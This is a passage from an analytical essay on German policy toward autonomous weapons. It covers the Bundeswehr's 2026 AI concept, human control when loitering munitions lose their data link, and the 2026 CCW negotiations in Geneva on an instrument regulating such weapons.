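This is looser than the 2018 study he co-wrote, which treated the frigate as an exception to a general limit. Now the frigate illustrated the rule. The second rule also excludes only weapons aimed exclusively at people, so a missile that searches for tanks could be allowed in the right surroundings, even though tanks have crews. Sauer had a good reason to drop the five numbered levels, since they ignore the surroundings. But nobody can tell from his two rules alone whether a particular use is allowed.

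### The defence ministry's concept of 2026

The Bundeswehr approved the purchase of loitering munitions before it had a strategy for artificial intelligence, as Stenglin reported for the news service Table.Media. The Federal Ministry of Defence (BMVg) had promised a concept for the autumn. The BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), an internal regulation for everything under the ministry's authority, came into force on 9 April 2026. A public version, based largely on the classified text, existed by August.

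The ministry's concept starts from Germany's political commitment, in the Paris declaration of February 2025, to "context-appropriate" human judgement and control over the use of force. It then distinguishes human control from human interaction. People will take part in selecting and attacking targets whenever possible, but not every use of a weapon requires this. Less interaction may be enough in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city.

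In *Autonome Waffen*, an article for the investigative newsroom Correctiv, Eckert (2026) asked the ministry what this meant in practice. A spokeswoman replied that the decision to use military force remains with people, and gave two examples of what a weapon might do without further human interaction. Once a person had released them, a ship's defences could fight off incoming missiles, drones or attack boats. A weapon could also lay down suppressive fire against enemy positions to rescue isolated soldiers. She did not specify which steps of an attack a person must always decide.

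Both examples go beyond what the 2018 study would have accepted, because attack boats can have crews and enemy positions normally contain soldiers. The second example also leaves unclear who or what chooses the target. If a soldier marks the positions and the weapon then fires at them, a person has chosen the target, much as with artillery. If software finds the positions itself, the weapon is at level 5 and firing at people.

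The ministry's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon does not help here because almost no weapon meets it. Such a weapon must be intended primarily to use lethal force against people alone. It must also perceive its surroundings and its own condition, assess the situation, decide, act rationally, evaluate the result and learn from it, all without any human influence or control. The definition excludes Harpy, which attacks radars, and Brimstone. Read literally, it would even exclude a drone that hunted people on its own but could not learn.

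The Bundestag's research service uses a much broader definition. Its paper *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), completed on 6 November for a member of parliament, follows the prevailing view, which is very close to the definition the task force recommended. The researchers do not think such weapons are unlawful in themselves. They discuss human control under headings such as understanding of the system, predictability, an effective chance to intervene and responsibility for the result. These criteria are more informative about the quality of a decision than a level number is.

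The concept meets the first of the five recommendations only in part. Germany now has a public document, but it covers AI in general, from personnel management to weapons, and is not a policy on autonomy in weapons. The definition differs greatly from the Red Cross's. The concept is also not a statute, which the third recommendation calls for, and its statement that some attacks need no human interaction rules out a limit at level 3. The government told parliament that armed unmanned systems are subject to the same requirements of international and constitutional law as other weapons, according to the Bundestag's news item of 16 November, *Vorgaben beim Einsatz bewaffneter unbemannter Systeme* (2026).

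The ministry's training requirements come closest to the study. Staff who use AI must be able to check whether its results are plausible and recognise wrong suggestions. Managers learn to decide when to allow, limit or stop its use, and to take responsibility for that decision. In critical areas, people must keep practising without AI so that they can carry on if an enemy disrupts it. These are reasonable measures against automation bias. The concept also separates the development of AI systems, including machine learning, from their operation, so that the systems don't enter undefined states during use. In principle, this prevents a weapon's behaviour from changing in the field after it has been tested.

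It remains hard to say what the concept forbids. The Bundeswehr (2026) says on its website that people will keep making the important decisions, but this assurance does not specify which decisions count as important. In *Die Grenzen der Automatisierung im Krieg*, the legal scholar Marxsen (2026) also thinks that the idea of human control needs a clearer definition. The ministry was right to take the surroundings into account, but a rule that requires human interaction "whenever possible" gives a court or a parliamentary committee very little to check.

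### Speed, jamming and lost data links

The first military argument for looser limits is speed. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, holds that only AI can repel attacks that use AI. The BMVg expects that opponents may increasingly hand decisions to fully autonomous systems, which would make the battlefield faster and deadlier for German soldiers. It therefore wants its risk assessments to include the risk of *not* using AI, such as inferiority to an enemy or the loss of capabilities when personnel are scarce.

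This is convincing for defence against missiles and shells, for which the 2018 study had already made an exception. It is less convincing for attacks that the Bundeswehr plans itself, because it often has some choice about when to strike. Some cases fall in between, such as a raid by crewed fast boats, where waiting for approval could lead to the loss of a ship and automatic fire could hit people who pose no threat.

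Jamming is a separate problem, and the Bundeswehr's new loitering munitions have made it urgent. In November 2026 a German brigade in Lithuania was testing the HX-2, made by the German company Helsing. *Bundestags-Studie zu autonomen Waffen* (Wiegold 2026), a post on the defence blog Augen geradeaus!, reports that the software in these munitions does much of the work of finding and assigning targets, while an operator monitors it and confirms or approves the steps. This corresponds to level 3, but it is the journalist's account, not a published ministry rule.

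The arrangement depends on a radio link, which an enemy will try to jam. If the link breaks during the final approach, the munition can fly on to its target by itself. Parliament's researchers, whom Wiegold quotes, do not think this necessarily ends human control. They report a demand that the weapon attack only a specific target identified beforehand, rather than search for anything that fits a general profile. The area and time in which it may act alone should be extremely small, and it should switch itself off or return to base when it reaches either limit. People must also be able to predict with sufficient certainty what will happen in the area, and to establish before launch that the attack will be lawful.

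Sauer concluded that the Bundeswehr's munitions raise no problem of control if soldiers use them correctly. He is right about a munition that loses contact after an operator has approved its target. That meets level 3, which requires a person to make the choice, but not level 1, which requires that someone can still call off the attack if a civilian walks into view. However, if jamming cuts the link while the munition is still searching, nobody has approved a target, and a munition that went on to choose its own would have moved from level 3 to level 5. According to the researchers, partly autonomous weapons that lose contact usually crash or destroy themselves, depending on their programming.

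## Reception, the foundation's later events and the treaty talks in Geneva

Independent assessments of the 2018 study appear to be rare. The printed edition has run out, but that is weak evidence of a wide readership because the size of the print run is not known. Most of the later work that clearly continues the study comes from its own authors.

### Readers, and later work by the authors

Later German papers often make similar recommendations, but this does not prove that the study influenced them, because it was not the first to make such recommendations. Three months before it appeared, a paper from the Bundeswehr University Munich, *The security-policy effects of digitisation* (2018), recommended a national policy document to keep the selection and attack of targets under meaningful human control. Sauer works at that university, so the two texts may not be independent. A connection between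 the study and the Green party's parliamentary questions of 2018 is plausible, but the timing alone does not establish one.

Parliament's technology assessment office published a much longer report, *Autonome Waffensysteme*, two years later. Grünwald and Kehl (2020) did not use a strict definition. They observed that states tend to assume a treaty would regulate whatever counts as an autonomous weapon, and choose their definitions to suit their interests. Their working description requires a weapon to respond purposefully to unforeseen events in a complex environment, with little or no human control. By that description, no autonomous weapon existed in 2020, and the 2018 study's examples, Harpy and Brimstone, were at most forerunners.

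The two reports are closer on human control. Grünwald and Kehl also find the phrase "human in the loop" far too crude. They write that many non-governmental organisations and some states understand meaningful human control to require that the operator has adequate information about the attack's aim, effects and context, that a person starts the attack by a deliberate act, and that the people responsible can be held to account. The second condition would rule out level 4 of the study's scale, where the weapon attacks unless somebody stops it.

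Sauer repeated the study's main demands later in 2018 in *Artificial Intelligence in the Armed Forces*, a working paper for the Federal Academy for Security Policy (BAKS). He added a review of the rules every five years and possible exceptions for older weapons, such as certain sea mines. He asked only for a policy directive, not the legal requirement proposed in the study.

He also gave the dignity argument a new emphasis. The dead may not much care whether an algorithm or a person killed them, he wrote, but a society whose conscience is no longer troubled by killing in war risks giving up its most basic values. Because this version concerns the people doing the killing, it avoids the objection that victims of artillery cannot appeal to anyone's mercy either. Its weakness is that an officer who releases an autonomous weapon over an area can feel troubled by the result, just as an artillery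 officer can.

In a separate article, Hansen and Sauer argued that growing autonomy in American weapons would not make the United States safer in the medium or long run. Suchman's chapter in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) extends the idea of meaningful human control from military operations to democratic governance. The study had touched on this in its call for societies to keep control of how their armed forces decide whom to target. Democratic control matters because an operator can judge every target carefully even in a war in which the public has no say.

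### From German policy to the "Global Majority"

On 6 June 2023 the foundation's Prague office and the Institute of International Relations Prague held a public evening event called *Killed by algorithm?* The programme began with a short film, *Immoral Code*. Verity Coyle, of Amnesty International and the Stimson Center, and Jan Švec, of the Prague institute, were then to take questions, with Klára Votavová as moderator. The topics were the risks of autonomous weapons, the need for international rules, the European Union's planned law on AI and what governments could do; they did not include the Bundeswehr.

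An undated video essay, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and the Global Majority*, moves further from the German debate. "Global Majority" is a term for the peoples of Africa, Asia and Latin America and their descendants, who make up most of humanity. The foundation's Global Unit for Human Security produced the film, which has six speakers:

- Laura Varella of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom
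- Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at Notre Dame
- Adedeji Ebo of the UN's disarmament office
- Richard Moyes of the British organisation Article 36
- Ishmael Bhila, a doctoral researcher at Paderborn and a campaigner with Stop Killer Robots
- María Pía Devoto, who directs an Argentine policy association

Only Bhila works in Germany, and nobody represents the German government or its armed forces.

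"Human security", the theme of the foundation's *Human Security* dossier, puts individuals and communities at the centre of security policy. The 2018 study dealt with what Germany should allow its armed forces to do. The film focuses more on people who may suffer from weapons that powerful states design and use, and on bias in the technology. The foundation presents it as a call to "reflect, resist and reimagine", without specific demands on the German government. It also describes lethal autonomous weapons as only "inching closer to becoming reality", although its own study had found some already in service.

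Some evidence supports the concern about bias. In *Maschine am Abzug*, a guest article for the digital rights site netzpolitik.org, Rohrbach (2026) points out that facial recognition works less well on women and people of colour, and that emotion-recognition systems have rated Black people as more aggressive than white people. An army might use such software to judge whether someone wants to attack or surrender. These findings concern civilian systems and matter only for weapons that use comparable software, so they do not apply to a missile looking for tanks. With weapons aimed at individual people, errors may affect some groups more than others, a problem that the 2018 study largely passes over in its discussion of distinction.

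### What the sixth recommendation would ban

The last of the study's six recommendations is that Germany should step up its support for a legally binding and verifiable international ban, and Amoroso and colleagues wanted it to take a leading role. The proposed ban covers all weapons with autonomy in the critical functions in the English text, but only autonomous weapons outside human control in the German summary.

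The English version prohibits Brimstone's lock-on mode because the missile selects its own target. Under the German version, whether the mode is prohibited depends on whether setting the search area in advance counts as control. The authors and the British government disagree on that point.

The German version is probably closer to what the authors meant, since they say elsewhere that a treaty could exempt defences against incoming munitions. If human control means at least level 3, as they propose, the two versions differ mainly over those defences. But other governments never agreed to that standard, and without it the German version could permit almost any weapon whose owner claims to control it. The German version also closely resembles the 2018 coalition pledge, so a German government could say it was already following the recommendation without reconsidering any weapon.

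Verification is difficult under both versions. In his BAKS paper, Sauer explains that engineers can add autonomy to old weapons, and that new remotely controlled ones will almost certainly have optional autonomous modes. Nobody will be able to tell how autonomous a weapon is by looking at it. Inspectors would need access to its software or to records of past attacks, and armed forces have good reasons to keep both secret.

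### Germany's middle course

Germany was active in Geneva before the study appeared. It chaired the last informal meeting of experts, in April 2016, and convened an international panel of researchers in Berlin to inform the talks. When the formal expert group first met, in November 2017, Germany and France presented a joint paper. Amoroso and colleagues call Germany's role positive and productive.

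By the second half of 2018, 26 states were demanding a ban, with Austria especially active. Germany had not joined them, despite the governing parties' pledges. It was working with France towards a political declaration and other non-binding steps, which the two countries hoped would gradually bring supporters and opponents of a ban together. Sauer saw a risk that other states would treat the declaration as the end of the process and that the talks would stop long before they reached a ban. In the BAKS paper, he urged Germany to state its goal more clearly in 2019 and press for a mandate to negotiate.

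Germany's position in 2026 is less clear. Rohrbach counts it among the supporters of binding regulation since the debate began. But *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol at the decisive conference in November. Both accounts may be right, since a government can want binding rules eventually and accept vaguer wording to keep Russia and the United States in the talks. That would be much the same middle course as in 2018 and would carry the same risk.

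Germany did not lead the most visible initiatives either. The Netherlands chaired the expert group, Brazil spoke for the states that wanted to start negotiating, Peru drafted the proposal for a protocol, and Switzerland presided over the conference.

### The expert text of September 2026

In 2023 the member states of the CCW asked the expert group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This allowed diplomats to draft rules without first deciding whether the rules would be legally binding. From 2024 the Dutch chair presented successive drafts, known as the "rolling text".

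Support for the drafts grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states that were ready to negotiate on this basis. Seventy of them were among the CCW's 128 members.

These states had endorsed the text as it stood before the end of the group's final session, which ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. According to Rohrbach, American and Russian delegates then attacked even wording that had seemed settled for years. The group removed a reference to ethical standards, an explicit reference to human rights and a requirement that a person check targets generated by AI. It also weakened or deleted passages on applying existing law, including one on when a state must review a weapon again, for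 instance after a software update.

The loss of the human check matters most for the 2018 study's proposals because the requirement resembled a basic form of level 3. The requirement might not have achieved much without a rule on time and information. Israeli soldiers reportedly spent only 20 seconds on each human target that an AI system called Lavender generated in Gaza, and regularly checked only whether the person was male. Those checks would probably have satisfied a bare requirement for a human check.

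The change on software updates is harder to justify. The earlier text would only have clarified an existing duty to review weapons, without creating a new prohibition, and a review done before an update cannot show that the new software is lawful.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group's mandate ended in 2026, so the CCW's Seventh Review Conference had to decide what would follow. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the responsible committee, proposed negotiations on a protocol, an additional treaty under the convention. States would meet for 15 days in each of the next two years and complete a draft by 2028. Seven countries had asked for a faster timetable, with 25 days of talks and a draft in 2027. The proposal seemed to have strong political support, since 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October (Løvold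 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

Counts of states that favour a treaty vary because they measure different things. Automated Decision Research lists 130 states that have at some point expressed general support for a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 midway through the conference, and Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) put the number at around 100. The 76 states that wanted to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text included some that had not explicitly endorsed a binding treaty.

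The CCW works by consensus, so a majority could not decide the matter. When the conference opened on 16 November, Russia objected to the agenda. It blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts.

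Løvold followed the drafting in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026):

| Stage | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Proposal before the conference | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Still disputed, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
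| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", its legal force left open |
| Final decision, early Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By 3:30 on Saturday morning, the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had both been removed from the text. The expert group is to report in 2028.

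*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the Swiss foreign ministry welcomed the decision as a significant step forward. Løvold, who favours a treaty, sees a non-committal process in which Russia and the United States each keep a veto. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

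The diplomat's view seems about right. The previous mandate covered only elements of an instrument, whereas states have now agreed to draft the instrument itself. This is progress, but states have still not settled the main question from 2023, whether the rules will be binding, and any member can still block a decision.

### Whether to leave the consensus forum

Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons must now work outside the CCW. Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials are more cautious and want states to be prepared to consider a new process outside the convention.

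Governments have negotiated weapons bans outside the CCW before. Those that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions left the CCW process and concluded separate treaties in 1997 and 2008, without the United States or Russia. The UN General Assembly set up the negotiations for the nuclear ban treaty, which the foundation held up as an example in its preface, by majority vote.

The argument for staying in the CCW is that the major military powers belong to it and would be unlikely to join a treaty made without them. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, thought the outcome showed that multilateral diplomacy can still produce concrete results in a deeply divided world. A weak text that Russia and the United States accept might restrain them more than a strong one they ignore, but only if it contains real limits, which the November decision does not guarantee.

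The choice also depends on why a state wants a ban. A treaty without the United States, Russia and China would do little about the arms races and clashes between swarms that the 2018 study warns about. The dignity argument does not depend on what rivals do. If it is wrong for Germany to let software decide whom to kill, it remains wrong for Germany even if Russia does it, and Germany could commit to a ban with any other states that agree.

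A smaller treaty might also put pressure on states that did not join by stigmatizing the weapons. This would probably be harder than it was with mines, because a photograph can identify a mine but cannot show whether a person or a drone's software chose the target.

If such a treaty came about, Germany would have to consider how its forces could fight alongside the United States and Britain, two of its main allies, which resist binding rules. Its own guidelines allow some attacks without further human interaction, so it would also have to consider which of its plans it was willing to give up.

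States can work in more than one forum. In 2020 Grünwald and Kehl discussed making full use of the CCW while also working more widely outside it. Preparing a separate treaty could help its supporters in Geneva. Stanciuc relays a Brazilian diplomat's account to Politico that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours of the November conference because they were afraid of leaving with nothing. They would have had less reason to give way if they could already negotiate elsewhere.
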